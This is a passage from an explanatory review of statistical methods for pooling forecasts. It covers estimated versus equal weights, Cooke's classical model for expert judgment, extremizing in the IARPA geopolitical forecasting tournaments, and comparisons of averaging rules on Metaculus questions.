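and the other forecast gets 1 − w. If the errors are uncorrelated, this becomes σ₂² / (σ₁² + σ₂²), so a forecaster with twice the error variance gets half the weight.

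Correlated errors make the weights hard to estimate. If the error variances are 1 and 1.5, the weights are 0.96 and 0.04 at a correlation of 0.8, but 1.35 and −0.35 at a correlation of 0.9. The second weight turns negative because the formula uses the worse forecast to estimate the error that both share and then subtracts it. A pooler who can't tell a correlation of 0.8 from 0.9 doesn't know whether to give the worse forecast a small positive weight or a large negative one.

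Equal weights are optimal if all forecasters have the same error variance and every pair has the same correlation. For forecasts of whole distributions, *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) shows that if all forecasters have the same expected score, the best fixed weights maximize expected disagreement. As in the decomposition of the crowd's error, the weights then do not affect the average individual error, so only the variance of the forecasts matters.

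### The combination puzzle

*Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set* (Stock and Watson, 2004) used quarterly data for 1959 to 1999, with up to 73 predictors per country. Forecasts from single predictors were unstable over time and across countries, and on average they did worse than an autoregression, which predicts growth from its own past. Combinations often beat the autoregression, but the most successful ones, such as the plain mean, responded least to each forecast's recent accuracy. Stock and Watson called this the forecast combination puzzle, because a method that uses more information should do better.

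The M competitions, which Spyros Makridakis has organized since 1982, show something similar on a larger scale. Entrants forecast the next values of many real time series. In the first competition, on 1,001 series, averages of several methods did better than the individual methods. The fourth, M4, used 100,000 series in 2018, and 12 of its 17 most accurate entries were combinations. The table shows four results on M4's main error measure, on which a simple seasonal benchmark scores 1 and lower is better.

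| M4 forecast | Score |
|---|---|
| Hybrid of exponential smoothing and a neural network (1st place) | 0.821 |
| Combination with weights learned by an algorithm (2nd) | 0.838 |
| Median of four standard methods (6th) | 0.848 |
| Plain average of three smoothing methods (organizers' benchmark) | 0.898 |

A combination with learned weights took second place, but the unweighted median of four well-chosen methods scored within about 1% of it. The choice of methods to combine mattered more than the weights. In the next competition, M5, which used Walmart sales data, the winner averaged several machine-learning models with equal weights.

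### What it costs to estimate weights

The formula for optimal weights assumes that the pooler knows the error variances. In practice he estimates them from past errors, and the estimates contain errors of their own. Suppose two forecasters have uncorrelated errors with variances 1 and 1.5. The optimal weight on the better forecaster is 0.6, which gives an error variance of 0.36 × 1 + 0.16 × 1.5 = 0.600. Equal weights give 0.625, so the most that weighting can gain is 4%. For any other weight w, the error variance is

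0.6 + 2.5 (w − 0.6)²

At a weight of 0.7 the gain has disappeared, and at 0.8 the error variance is 0.7, worse than with equal weights. The table shows the average result when the errors are normally distributed and the pooler estimates each forecaster's variance from a limited number of past errors. The last column shows the result when the pooler moves each estimated weight halfway back to 0.5.

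| Past errors per forecaster | Equal weights | Estimated weights | Estimated weights, moved halfway to equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.625 | 0.654 | 0.621 |
| 20 | 0.625 | 0.628 | 0.614 |
| 50 | 0.625 | 0.611 | 0.609 |
| 100 | 0.625 | 0.606 | 0.608 |
| Unlimited | 0.625 | 0.600 | 0.606 |

Estimated weights start to beat equal weights after about 23 past errors, which is almost six years of quarterly forecasts. With 100 past errors, the improvement is only 3%.

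Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, reached this explanation through simulations and a reanalysis of one of Stock and Watson's earlier studies. They also support the common advice to ignore correlations between forecasters' errors when estimating weights. With error variances of 1 and 1.5, ignoring the correlation always leads toward weights of 0.6 and 0.4, even when the optimal weights are 1.35 and −0.35. This gives up part of the possible gain but avoids the extreme weights that a badly estimated correlation can produce.

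Estimation error grows with the number of forecasters, because n forecasters require n − 1 estimated weights. If a pooler estimates them all by regression on T past questions, taking correlations between forecasters into account, and the errors are normally distributed, the expected squared error exceeds that of the true optimal weights by a share of about (n − 1) / (T − n). For 20 forecasters and 40 past quarters, that share is 19/20, so estimation nearly doubles the expected squared error. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of 50 years of research, cites work by Graham Elliott that bounds the gain from using optimal instead of equal weights and finds that it is often too small to offset estimation error.

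Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues add in *The forecast combination puzzle* (2016) that estimated weights can bias a combination even when every forecast in it is unbiased. With two forecasters, the combined error is w × e₁ + (1 − w) × e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are their errors and w is the weight on the first. If w is fixed and both forecasts are unbiased, this error averages zero. But if w tends to be high when e₁ is above e₂, the average is positive. This could happen if an oil shock makes the first model look accurate in the data used to set the weights, then leads it to forecast too high the following year.

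Forecasters' relative skill can also change. Suppose the two forecasters swap places after the pooler has learned the weight of 0.6, so the one with the larger weight now has the larger error variance. The combination's error variance rises to 0.70. Even if his estimates were perfect, a pooler who keeps using 0.6 needs the ranking to hold at least three times out of four to beat equal weights. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) lists such changes among the explanations for the puzzle, along with forecasts that are all so weak that the best weights are nearly equal.

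Economists may also have too little data to detect small gains from estimated weights. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) argues that standard tests of forecast accuracy can't distinguish estimated weights from equal ones, because uncertainty in the underlying forecasting models is much larger than the effect of the weights. Finding no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that estimated weights are useless, though it does suggest that the choice of weights rarely matters much in practice.

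### Moving weights toward equality

Shrinkage moves the estimated weights part of the way toward equal weights. In the table above, moving halfway beats equal weights in every row and beats the raw estimates with fewer than about 70 past errors. With only ten past errors, moving about 70% of the way would be best, giving 0.618. The weights should be closer to equal when there is less data and when the forecasters are more similar.

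Surveys of professional forecasters suit this comparison because dozens of economists at banks and research institutes answer the same questions every quarter. In 2013, Genre, Kenny, Meyler and Timmermann tested many combinations, including performance weights and shrinkage, on the European Central Bank's survey. Few beat the simple average for growth and unemployment, but the evidence for more refined methods was stronger for inflation.

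In 2019, Diebold and Shin used a method that sets some forecasters' weights to zero and shrinks the rest toward equality. In hindsight, the best settings discarded most of the forecasters and averaged the rest equally. Rules based on this finding beat both the mean and the median of the same survey. Diebold and Shin had designed the rules after studying that survey, so the result needs confirmation on other data. The rules may have worked because choosing whom to include is easier than estimating a separate weight for everyone.

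### Cooke's classical model

Risk analysts ask a small panel of experts about quantities that nobody will observe for years, such as how much melting ice sheets will add to sea level, so they can't wait for the experts to build a track record. In the 1980s Roger Cooke of Delft University of Technology developed what he called the classical model. It tests the experts on seed questions, which come from their own field and have answers that the analyst knows, or will soon know, but the experts don't.

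Each expert answers a seed question with three numbers: a low value, a median and a high value. She thinks the truth has a 5% chance of falling below the low value and a 5% chance of exceeding the high one. The three numbers divide the possible answers into four bins with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. If she is well calibrated, the true answers to ten seed questions should fall into the bins 0.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 0.5 times on average.

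The calibration score measures how surprising the actual counts would be if her probabilities were right. With N seed questions, s as the share of true answers in each bin and p as the probability she gave that bin, the analyst computes

2N × sum of s ln(s/p)

and finds the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom would be at least this large. The result, a p-value, is the score. It is high for a well-calibrated expert and close to zero for a badly calibrated one.

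The information score is higher for experts who give narrower ranges. The analyst takes the smallest interval that contains every expert's numbers and the true answer, widens it by 10% at each end, and measures how much more concentrated the expert's distribution is than a uniform one over the widened interval. If the widened interval runs from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 20, 50 and 80 scores 0.23, and one who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15.

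An expert's weight is proportional to the product of her two scores. In the following example panel, each expert has answered ten seed questions.

| Expert | True answers in each bin | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, wide ranges | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 34% |
| B, narrow ranges | 1, 4, 3, 2 | 0.31 | 1.15 | 0.36 | 65% |
| C, narrow ranges | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.15 | 0.002 | 0.4% |

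Information scores usually differ by a small factor, while calibration scores can differ by a factor of thousands. An expert therefore can't make up for bad calibration with precise forecasts, but precision helps to decide between experts who are reasonably calibrated.

The last step is to set a cutoff, and experts whose calibration score falls below it get no weight. The analyst tries different cutoffs, scores each resulting pool on the seed questions as if it were another expert, and keeps the cutoff whose pool has the highest product of calibration and information. The final forecast is the weighted linear pool of the remaining experts' distributions.

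Cooke rejects adding up a proper score, such as the Brier score, over the seed questions. *Response to discussants* (Cooke, 2008) gives an example with two weather forecasters, who each give a 5% chance of rain on 100 days, 15% on another 100, and so on up to 95%. The first forecaster's probabilities exactly match how often it rains. For the second, it never rains when he says less than 50% and always rains when he says more. The second forecaster is badly calibrated but has the better (lower) Brier score, 0.083 against 0.168.

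Cooke argues that scoring individual forecasts and checking calibration are different goals. But the second forecaster is more useful to anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, because his forecasts separate wet days from dry ones perfectly. For yes/no questions, a weighting method that ranks him below the first forecaster rewards the wrong thing.

### Testing the weights on new questions

In 2008, Cooke and Louis Goossens published results from 45 expert panels, and the classical model scored higher than equal weights in 44 of them. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that this comparison favoured the classical model, because Cooke and Goossens scored the pools with the same seed questions and formula that had determined the weights.

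Clemen (2008), in *Comments*, tested performance weights on questions that had not been used to set them. He removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the others, and tested the new pool on the removed question. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Cooke checked half of these results and confirmed them, but he objected that removing a question raises the weight of the experts who did badly on it, so the pool relies more on them when it predicts that question.

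Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, illustrate the bias with a coin. One expert says heads has an 80% chance and another says 20%. After five heads and five tails, the experts get equal weight and the pooled forecast is 50%. If we remove one tail, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the pool gives the missing tail a probability of 32%. Over ten such removals, one for each flip, the weighted pool gives the results a probability about 87 times lower than the equal-weight pool does.

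The bias is real, but it exaggerates a loss of accuracy that would exist without it. If the weights stayed at four to one and the pool had to predict ten new tosses of a fair coin, it would still do worse than equal weights, typically by a factor of about 2, because the weights reflect luck. With few seed questions, some of the difference between experts is always luck.

Cooke split the seed questions in half, set the weights on one half and scored the pool on the other. In 13 studies with at least 16 seed questions, performance weights won 20 of 26 comparisons. In 2014, Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani tried every possible split in 62 studies, and performance weights won in 45 of them. Using Clemen's method, Lin and Cheng first found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies, but later found no significant difference across 40.

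Colson and Cooke applied Eggstaff's method to 33 newer and more uniform studies, focusing on splits that used 80% of the seed questions to set the weights. The performance-weighted pool outscored the equal-weighted pool on the held-out questions in 26 studies. The probability of at least that many wins by chance is 0.001. The performance-weighted pool's score there was typically 1.4 times that of the equal-weighted pool, compared with 3.4 times on the questions used to set the weights.

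This gain came entirely from narrower ranges. On held-out questions, the weighted pool was twice as informative as the equal one, but its calibration score was about three quarters as high. Whether this is an improvement depends on the decision, since someone designing a flood barrier may prefer the wider, better-calibrated range. But the classical model also does well on measures other than its own. In Eggstaff's data, the weighted pool's median was closer to the truth than the equal pool's in 74% of comparisons. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2021) reports that, in data from 530 experts, the medians of performance-weighted pools improved on a plain combination of the experts' medians by 65%.

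In the latest reanalysis, *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, Calleo (2026) questions the calibration score's assumption that seed questions are independent, since analysts often ask about the same indicator in several regions or years. For example, a worldwide rise in terrorism would push many answers into the same bin and make a good expert look badly calibrated. Calleo estimates that the 18 to 21 seed questions in three social-science studies carry as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones, though the figures depend on how he models the dependence.

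His simulations also show that the cutoff can increase error. With eight experts and 20 seed questions, weights without a cutoff reduced the error on new questions by roughly 13% to 19% compared with equal weights. Weights with the optimized cutoff ranged from 6% better than equal weights to 1% worse. The optimized cutoff left nearly all the weight on one or two experts, while the weights without a cutoff were spread over the equivalent of three or four. In one real study of political violence, where all 15 experts had calibration scores below 0.001, the optimized cutoff gave one expert 98% of the weight.

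Choosing the cutoff that looks best on the seed questions also introduces estimation error, and spreading the weight across more experts acts like shrinkage. In 2008 Cooke wrote that the volcanologist Willy Aspinall spread the weight by setting the cutoff low enough to keep every expert in the pool, which didn't fit the theory but "has worked well in practice".

### When a track record is worth using

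Differences between the forecasters partly explain the apparent contradiction between the two literatures. Macroeconomic forecasters use much the same data and models, so their optimal weights are close to equal. Experts differ greatly in how well they judge their own uncertainty. Calleo finds that 75% of 453 experts in 45 studies have calibration scores below 0.05, and in Colson and Cooke's data the best expert's score was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's.

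Large differences in skill are easier to detect, and weighting by them reduces error more. Suppose two forecasters have error variances of 1 and 4 instead of 1 and 1.5. Equal weights give an error variance of 1.25, which is worse than using the better forecaster alone, and optimal weights give 0.80. Estimated weights beat equal ones on average after only two past errors from each forecaster, with an error variance of 1.16.

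Short seed lists can identify badly calibrated experts even though, as critics often point out, they can't detect small differences in calibration. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe, who calculate that it would take 1,546 judgments to detect a difference of 0.1 in calibration. Ten questions can't separate an expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth 90% of the time from one whose ranges contain it 80% of the time. But they can easily identify an expert whose ranges miss the truth on six of the ten, because a calibrated expert would do that badly only about once in 7,000 such tests.

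Accuracy-based weights also help only if skill persists. A model that forecasts growth well in one decade may fail in the next, but an expert's overconfidence is more likely to be stable. In support of this, Cooke and colleagues found that randomly scrambling answers among experts could not reproduce the differences in performance seen in real panels.

The test questions have to resemble the real ones. In an early experiment by Cooke and his co-authors, experienced teachers at a technical training institution did much better than their students on technical questions, but only about as well as the students on questions outside their field. Reputation is a poor substitute for testing, because in the few panels where experts rated one another, those with higher ratings tended to have worse measured performance.

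The same conditions explain the M4 result, where an algorithm could learn weights from 100,000 series. They also apply to groups of language models. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) finds that Cooke's weights help most when some of the models are unreliable.

None of this evidence is about the probabilities of events. Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*, point out that all the results in favour of performance weights come from estimates of quantities, and that yes/no forecasts need many more seed questions. Suppose a series of events each has a 20% chance of happening, and one forecaster always says 20% while another always says 30%. The first forecaster's expected Brier score is better by only 0.01. On any one question, the first forecaster's score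 is better by 0.05 if the event doesn't happen and worse by 0.15 if it does, so the difference has a standard deviation of 0.08, eight times its average. It takes about 250 questions for the average difference to reach twice its standard error.

Hanea and colleagues therefore tried weights that need no seed questions, based on signs of good judgment such as the quality of people's reasoning and their willingness to change their minds. Most of these rules beat the mean and the median on three datasets, but most had very similar accuracy. For a panel with a few dozen resolved questions, it is sensible to exclude anyone whose record is clearly terrible and keep the other weights close to equal. Distinguishing more finely between forecasters takes hundreds of resolved questions, and the geopolitical forecasting tournaments were among the first to provide that many.

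## Results from the geopolitical forecasting tournaments of 2011 to 2015

From 2011 to 2015 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the U.S. intelligence agencies, ran a forecasting tournament called Aggregative Contingent Estimation, or ACE. Competing research teams recruited forecasters and submitted pooled probabilities for world events. The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and their colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania, won. One of the tournament's first questions, posted on 1 September 2011, was whether Serbia would become a candidate for European Union membership within four months, and it did not.

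### How the project worked

*Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes the tournaments' design. Each of the four seasons lasted about nine months, and 482 questions resolved in all. The median question stayed open for 82 days. Volunteers needed at least a bachelor's degree and had to take about two hours of psychological and political tests. Those who were active enough received a $150 or $250 gift certificate each season, regardless of accuracy, and leaderboards showed who was scoring best.

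The project randomly assigned new volunteers to forecast alone or in teams that could share information, and some in each group received training in probabilistic reasoning. Team members still gave their own probabilities and did not have to agree. From the second season, volunteers could also be assigned to trade in prediction markets. After each season, the project invited the top 2% of each group to work together as superforecasters the following year.

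*Probability aggregation in time-series* (2014) covers more than 2,300 volunteers and 166 yes/no questions from the first two seasons. On a question that stayed open for about a hundred days, most volunteers made only one or two forecasts, so anyone combining the forecasts had to mix fresh ones with stale ones. Every question also received at least one forecast of 0% and at least one of 100%. Log odds are infinite at those values, so anyone averaging log odds had to adjust the extreme forecasts.

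### The logit model

In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) derived a pooling rule and tested it on more than 1,300 people's forecasts for 69 of the tournament's questions. Like Baron and colleagues, they assume that forecasters are too cautious by a constant factor, so that each person's log odds equal the correct log odds divided by a number *a*, plus random error.

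Under this assumption, the best estimate of the correct log odds is a times the average of the forecasters' log odds. If G is the geometric mean of their odds, the pooled probability is

Gᵃ / (1 + Gᵃ)

This is the geometric mean of odds extremized away from 50%, with a as the extremizing factor. Only a has to be fitted, which limits the risk of overfitting.

The paper's extremizing method had a better Brier score than the mean, the median, the logarithmic pool and a linear pool corrected with a fitted curve. But *Aggregating forecasts*, a blog post that reviews the paper, points out that the real forecasts did not follow the distribution the model assumes. The result is good evidence that extremizing helped on these questions, but weaker evidence for the model's explanation of why.

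The best factor was also very uncertain. The same post gives a range of 1.161 to 3.921 for the value that minimizes the Brier score. A factor of 1.161 changes a pooled forecast of 70% to 73%, while a factor of 3.921 changes it to 97%. The panel of 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 60% has a geometric mean of odds equivalent to 11.9%, which the same two factors change to 8.9% and 0.04%, respectively.

No factor can correct a pooled forecast that is on the wrong side of 50%, and random error alone can put it there. Suppose the evidence supports 80%, a is 2, and the random error in each forecaster's log odds has a standard deviation of 1. About a quarter of forecasters will then be below 50%, and the average log odds of five of them will be below zero about 6% of the time. *Probability aggregation in time-series*, which extends the model to forecasts that arrive on different days, found the same problem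 in simulations. Its method recovered the correct probability more accurately when forecasters were overconfident than when they were underconfident, because noise more easily pushes an underconfident forecast across 50%.

### Polls against markets

In a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens, and the price serves as the group's probability. The project's markets used play money and contracts that paid $100, so a price of $30 meant 30%. In its polls, people gave probabilities directly and received scores for them. Tetlock told Penn Today that in theory markets should "always win" (*Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*).

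*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017) reports an experiment comparing prediction markets with polls. Over two seasons, researchers randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to a market or a poll and had them forecast 261 events. In both seasons, market prices were more accurate than the plain mean of the poll forecasts. Polls of people working in teams were more accurate than the market once the researchers dropped older forecasts, gave more weight to people with good records, and recalibrated the result.

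A plain mean gives a forecast from two months ago as much weight as one from this morning, while in a prediction market a trader with news can move the price at once. Removing old forecasts from a poll gives it some of the market's advantage.

The polls' lead over the markets was largest at the start of long questions. Atanasov and colleagues suggest that traders hesitate to tie up money in a contract that will not pay out for months. Such hesitation is a serious problem in a continuous double auction, the type of market used in the 2017 experiment, because every buyer needs a seller. If few people are trading, the price may not move even when someone has news.

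An alternative is a market with an automated trader that always quotes a price. If people have bought q₁ contracts on Yes and q₀ on No, the price of Yes is

100 × e^(q₁/b) / (e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₀/b))

The log odds of this price are (q₁ − q₀)/b, so each Yes contract bought raises them by 1/b. The project set b at 250, so buying 100 Yes contracts when the price is $50 raises it to $59.87.

In the third season, the project randomly assigned forecasters to one of the two kinds of market. On 147 questions, the market with the automated trader had a Brier score of 0.211, against 0.245 for the double auction. These scores and those in the next table use Brier's original scale, from 0 to 2. The double auction did worst on questions with few traders.

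Market prices also leave out some of what traders know. Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, asked people trading on geopolitical events to also report their own probabilities. Combining these reports with the prices was significantly more accurate than using the prices alone. An organiser who already runs a market can collect this information by asking each trader one extra question.

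### Small elite crowds

By the fourth season there were enough superforecasters to fill both a market and a set of team polls. Atanasov and colleagues compared 122 superforecasters in a market and 139 in ten poll teams with ordinary forecasters, of whom there were more than 400 in each system. Both markets used the automated trader. The table shows Brier scores on 136 questions.

| Crowd | Market price | Team polls, plain mean | Team polls, full algorithm |
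|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forecasters | 0.215 | 0.228 | 0.203 |
| Superforecasters | 0.173 | 0.166 | 0.156 |

The full algorithm used only the most recent forecasts, weighted people mainly by past accuracy, and extremized the result. The most accurate forecaster got 13 to 16 times the weight of a forecaster of median accuracy. Atanasov and colleagues fitted these settings on the first three seasons, so the fourth season was a fair test.

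The choice of forecasters affected accuracy more than the choice of formula. Among ordinary forecasters, the full algorithm improved the plain mean's score by 0.025. Taking the plain mean of a third as many superforecasters instead improved it by 0.062. The superforecasters' advantage was statistically significant and also appeared in the log score. The difference between polls and markets was not significant (p = 0.13).

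Averaging log odds instead of probabilities made almost no difference once the algorithm included the other adjustments. For the superforecasters, the algorithm scored 0.156 when it averaged probabilities and 0.157 when it averaged log odds.

Atanasov and colleagues also split the Brier score into calibration error and discrimination, which measures how well forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not. In the polls, calibration error was nearly the same for the superforecasters (0.009) and the others (0.008), but discrimination was 0.44 for the superforecasters and 0.37 for the others. Extremizing can correct calibration, but it can't change how a crowd ranks events by likelihood. Because the ordinary crowd's calibration error was already so low, a better extremizing factor could hardly have improved its forecasts.

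Extremizing the elite market's fourth-season prices by 1.32, the factor that had worked best in the third season, improved their score from 0.173 to 0.161. The best factor in hindsight was 1.75, which gave 0.158. The more moderate factor from the previous season therefore captured most of the possible improvement.

Some of the superforecasters' advantage may come from working with other able people and attending workshops together. In the market, though, they worked independently and still scored 20% better than ordinary traders. The comparison between the elite polls and the elite market is less secure, because the polls' slight lead could reflect who chose to join them. Of 107 returning superforecasters, 85 chose the polls, and returning superforecasters had been more accurate than new ones in the previous season.

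### What each rule improves

The tournament scores show which rules did best, but not how they did it. Satopää and colleagues' 2022 paper applies the distinction between bias, information and noise to the project's forecasts. In their model, an event happens if the sum of all the evidence for and against it, Z, is positive. Each forecaster forms an impression of Z:

- bias is the difference between the average impression and the average of Z;
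- information is the covariance between the impression and Z;
- noise is the rest of the impression's variance.

Forecasters are unaware of their own bias and noise, so they convert their impression into a probability as if it contained only information. Noise can therefore make them overconfident.

As an example of averaging in this model, suppose Z has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and all forecasters have the same evidence, with information of 0.3. They have no bias, but each forecaster's impression includes independent noise with a variance of 0.3. The table shows the expected Brier score of the probit average, on the usual scale of 0 to 1.

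| Forecasters | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected Brier score | 0.242 | 0.211 | 0.206 | 0.204 | 0.202 |

Averaging five forecasters gives three quarters of the possible gain in accuracy, and averaging twenty gives 94%. Averaging cannot remove the remaining error, because it comes from evidence that all the forecasters lack.

Satopää and colleagues found that the plain mean helps almost entirely by reducing noise, and that increasing the crowd from 5 to 75 people improved the averages only slightly. The probit average removed noise while leaving bias and information almost unchanged.

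Two other methods that need no past results, the project's prediction market and a regularized Bayesian aggregator, improved all three components. The market extracted more information than any of the formulas. The aggregator estimates how much of a panel's disagreement is noise and extremizes accordingly. With only five forecasters it matched the probit average, and it gained more from larger crowds. It assumes that larger crowds know more in total, so it moves their forecasts further from 50%.

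The Bayesian aggregator did worse than the probit average when nearly everyone in a crowd of ten came from the same team, because it treated some of the team's noise as private information. For superforecasters, none of the formulas that ignore past results did significantly better than an average. Satopää and colleagues conclude that most of the superforecasters' disagreement was noise, and that they shared most of their information with one another.

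Weeks before the outcome, individual forecasts tended to be too close to 50%, and extremizing helped mainly by correcting this bias. As the outcome approached, news reached some forecasters before others, and extremizing helped more by combining what they knew.

Satopää and colleagues then tested the adjustments that had performed best in the 2017 comparison, separately and together. Recalibration, which shifts the probit average up or down and makes it more or less extreme, did about as well alone as it did with recency and accuracy weights. When all three were used, recalibration accounted for nearly all the reduction in bias and most of the gain in information, while the two kinds of weights each accounted for about half the reduction in noise. The researchers fitted the adjustments for each question using all the other questions, including later ones that a forecaster working in real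 time would not have. Recalibration sometimes added noise to forecasts made long before the outcome, probably because it was fitted to chance patterns as if they were information.

### How many forecasters, and which

If a crowd's accuracy levels off after a few dozen people, an organiser can be selective. In 2014, Albert Mannes, Jack Soll and Richard Larrick proposed ranking judges by an indicator of ability, such as accuracy on recent questions, and averaging the judgments of the best few, for example five. They found that these "select crowds" were accurate across many kinds of data.

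A few good forecasters can be enough because forecasters' errors are correlated, which limits the gain from adding more people. Suppose the errors of 100 forecasters have a standard deviation of 10 points and a correlation of 0.3. The error of their average then has a standard deviation of 5.5 points. The average of five forecasters with the same correlation is more accurate if their individual errors have a standard deviation below about 8.4 points, which is only 17% lower than that of the full group. Averaging the top five is also less risky than following the single best forecaster, whose record may owe a lot to luck.

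Atanasov and colleagues tested the effect of crowd size alone by taking unweighted averages of the forecasts from random subsets of the ten superforecaster teams. The Brier score was 0.166 with all 139 people and 0.176 with two teams, or 24 to 28 people. In each of ten draws, the average of the two teams beat the full algorithm applied to more than 400 ordinary forecasters.

Selecting forecasters, like weighting them, works only if skill persists. Among people who did not reach the top 2%, the correlation between a forecaster's rank in one season and the next was 0.38 in the polls and 0.20 in the markets. With a correlation of 0.38, someone at the 90th percentile one year would on average be near the 65th the next. Market profits are a less reliable measure of skill because one large bet can determine a trader's result for the season. Still, the best traders were as accurate as the best poll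 forecasters when both later worked in the elite teams, so either system can find exceptional forecasters.

David Budescu and Eva Chen (2015) proposed a different criterion, which weights forecasters by their contribution to the crowd. A forecaster's contribution is the average difference, over past questions, between the crowd's score with her and its score without her. Forecasters who make the crowd's score worse get no weight, and the others get weight in proportion to their contribution.

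A forecaster's contribution to a crowd can differ greatly from their individual accuracy. Suppose four people each give a 90% chance to one event and 10% to another, and neither happens. Anna says 90% and 0%, and Ben says 70% and 57%. Their average Brier scores, on the 0-to-1 scale, are almost the same, at 0.405 for Anna and 0.407 for Ben. The mean forecast of the other four scores 0.410, which improves to 0.408 if Anna joins and 0.389 if Ben joins. Ben contributes more because he gives a lower probability to the event the crowd gets badly wrong, while Anna repeats the crowd's 90%.

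Contributions are as noisy as other track records and also depend on who else is in the crowd. If several people with Ben's views join, each adds less. In the tournament data, top performers also tended to make positive contributions, so the two criteria usually agreed.

### Limits of the tournament evidence

All of these results come from questions that resolved within months. The bias, information and noise analysis used only questions that stayed open for 180 days or less, and examined forecasts from the last 60 days before the outcome. It can't show how well the same people, or the same factor, would do on events ten or thirty years away. Selecting good forecasters requires a track record, and nobody can quickly build a comparable one on such distant events.

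The tournaments also provide little evidence about very small probabilities. The same analysis had a floor of 1%, so it could not test whether a forecast of 1 in 10,000 contained useful information. Even a dedicated test would need many questions. If a hundred independent events each have a 1% chance, there is a 37% chance that none happens, so seeing none happen would hardly distinguish a pooled forecast of 1% from one of 0.01%.

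The extremizing factors depend on when researchers fitted them. They fitted the logit model's factors, which ranged from 1.2 to 3.9, to the same data the factors were supposed to improve. The fourth-season test avoided this problem by using factors from earlier seasons, 1.5 for ordinary teams and 1.32 for superforecasters. The best factor for market prices still changed from 1.32 to 1.75 in a single year, with the same sponsor and the same kind of questions. These tournaments don't show whether the best factor for a different panel, with different shared information and longer horizons, would be above or below 1.

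## Results from open forecasting platforms

Anyone can register on an open forecasting platform and choose which questions to forecast, whereas the Good Judgment Project screened its volunteers and assigned them to groups. Metaculus, an open platform, is useful for comparing pooling rules because outsiders have been able to download its resolved questions and score any rule on them. Metaculus reports in *Less Noise, More Truth* that its pooled forecast, the Community Prediction, scored in the 99.5th percentile of a contest with thousands of entrants in 2023, and in the 97.7th percentile in 2024. These results show that the crowd beats most individuals, but not which way of pooling its forecasts is best.

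### Three averages on the same questions

In 2021 an independent analyst tested several ways of pooling forecasts on 847 resolved yes/no questions, which had a median of 78 forecasters each. The table shows the average log score of each method, with and without extra weight on recent forecasts.

| Rule | Equal weights | Recency weights |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.438 | 0.392 |
| Median | 0.417 | 0.380 |
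| Geometric mean of odds | 0.409 | 0.370 |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremized from 50% by 2.5 | 0.430 | 0.386 |

A score of 0.438 means that the pooled forecast typically gave the actual outcome a probability of about 65%, and a score of 0.370 means about 69%. The geometric mean of odds also beat the median and the arithmetic mean on the Brier score, even though the arithmetic mean is the pooling method matched to that score.

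Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved the log score more than the choice of average did. Replacing the arithmetic mean with the geometric mean of odds improved the score by 0.029 with equal weights and by 0.022 with recency weights. Adding recency weights improved each of the three averages by between 0.037 and 0.046. The arithmetic mean was the worst of the three, but with recency weights it beat the geometric mean of odds without them.

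The analyst gave no margins of error, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance. On a later set of 330 questions, with recent forecasts weighted more heavily in all three methods, the geometric mean of odds scored 0.290, the median 0.294 and the mean 0.310. The mean was still clearly the worst, but the other two were almost level.

These questions also can't test how the rules handle very small probabilities, because Metaculus accepted only whole percentages from 1% to 99% at the time (*How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality on Metaculus?*).

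A rule can win such a comparison for the wrong reason. The geometric mean of the raw probabilities, without rescaling, scored 0.368 with recency weights, slightly better than the geometric mean of odds. For forecasts of 10%, 30%, 40% and 90%, it gives 32%, while the geometric mean of odds gives 42%. Its answers are always lower, which helped because Metaculus users tended to overestimate the chance of Yes. When another analyst reversed every question, so that Yes became No, the rule pushed forecasts the wrong way and lost its advantage. A later rerun on the original questions also found no advantage.

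### Why old forecasts lose value

An old forecast can deserve less weight even if no news has arrived since it was made. Suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening within 100 days, and its chance of happening each day stays the same until it does. If it hasn't happened after 50 days, the chance that it happens in the remaining 50 is 16%, and after 90 days the chance for the remaining 10 is 3.5%. A forecast of 30% entered on the first day and never updated would by then be far too high.

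Throwing out old forecasts makes the average noisier because it leaves a smaller crowd. Suppose 100 people forecast one after another, each with an independent random error of 10 percentage points, while the right probability drifts a little between forecasts. The table shows the typical error of a plain average.

| Forecasts averaged | Drift of 0.1 points per forecast | Drift of 1 point per forecast |
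|---|---|---|
| Newest 5 | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| Newest 17 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| All 100 | 1.2 | 5.8 |

Every forecast is worth keeping on the slow question, but on the fast one, averaging only the newest 17 works best, and averaging all 100 is worse than averaging five. Anyone who uses one rule for every question has to compromise between the two.

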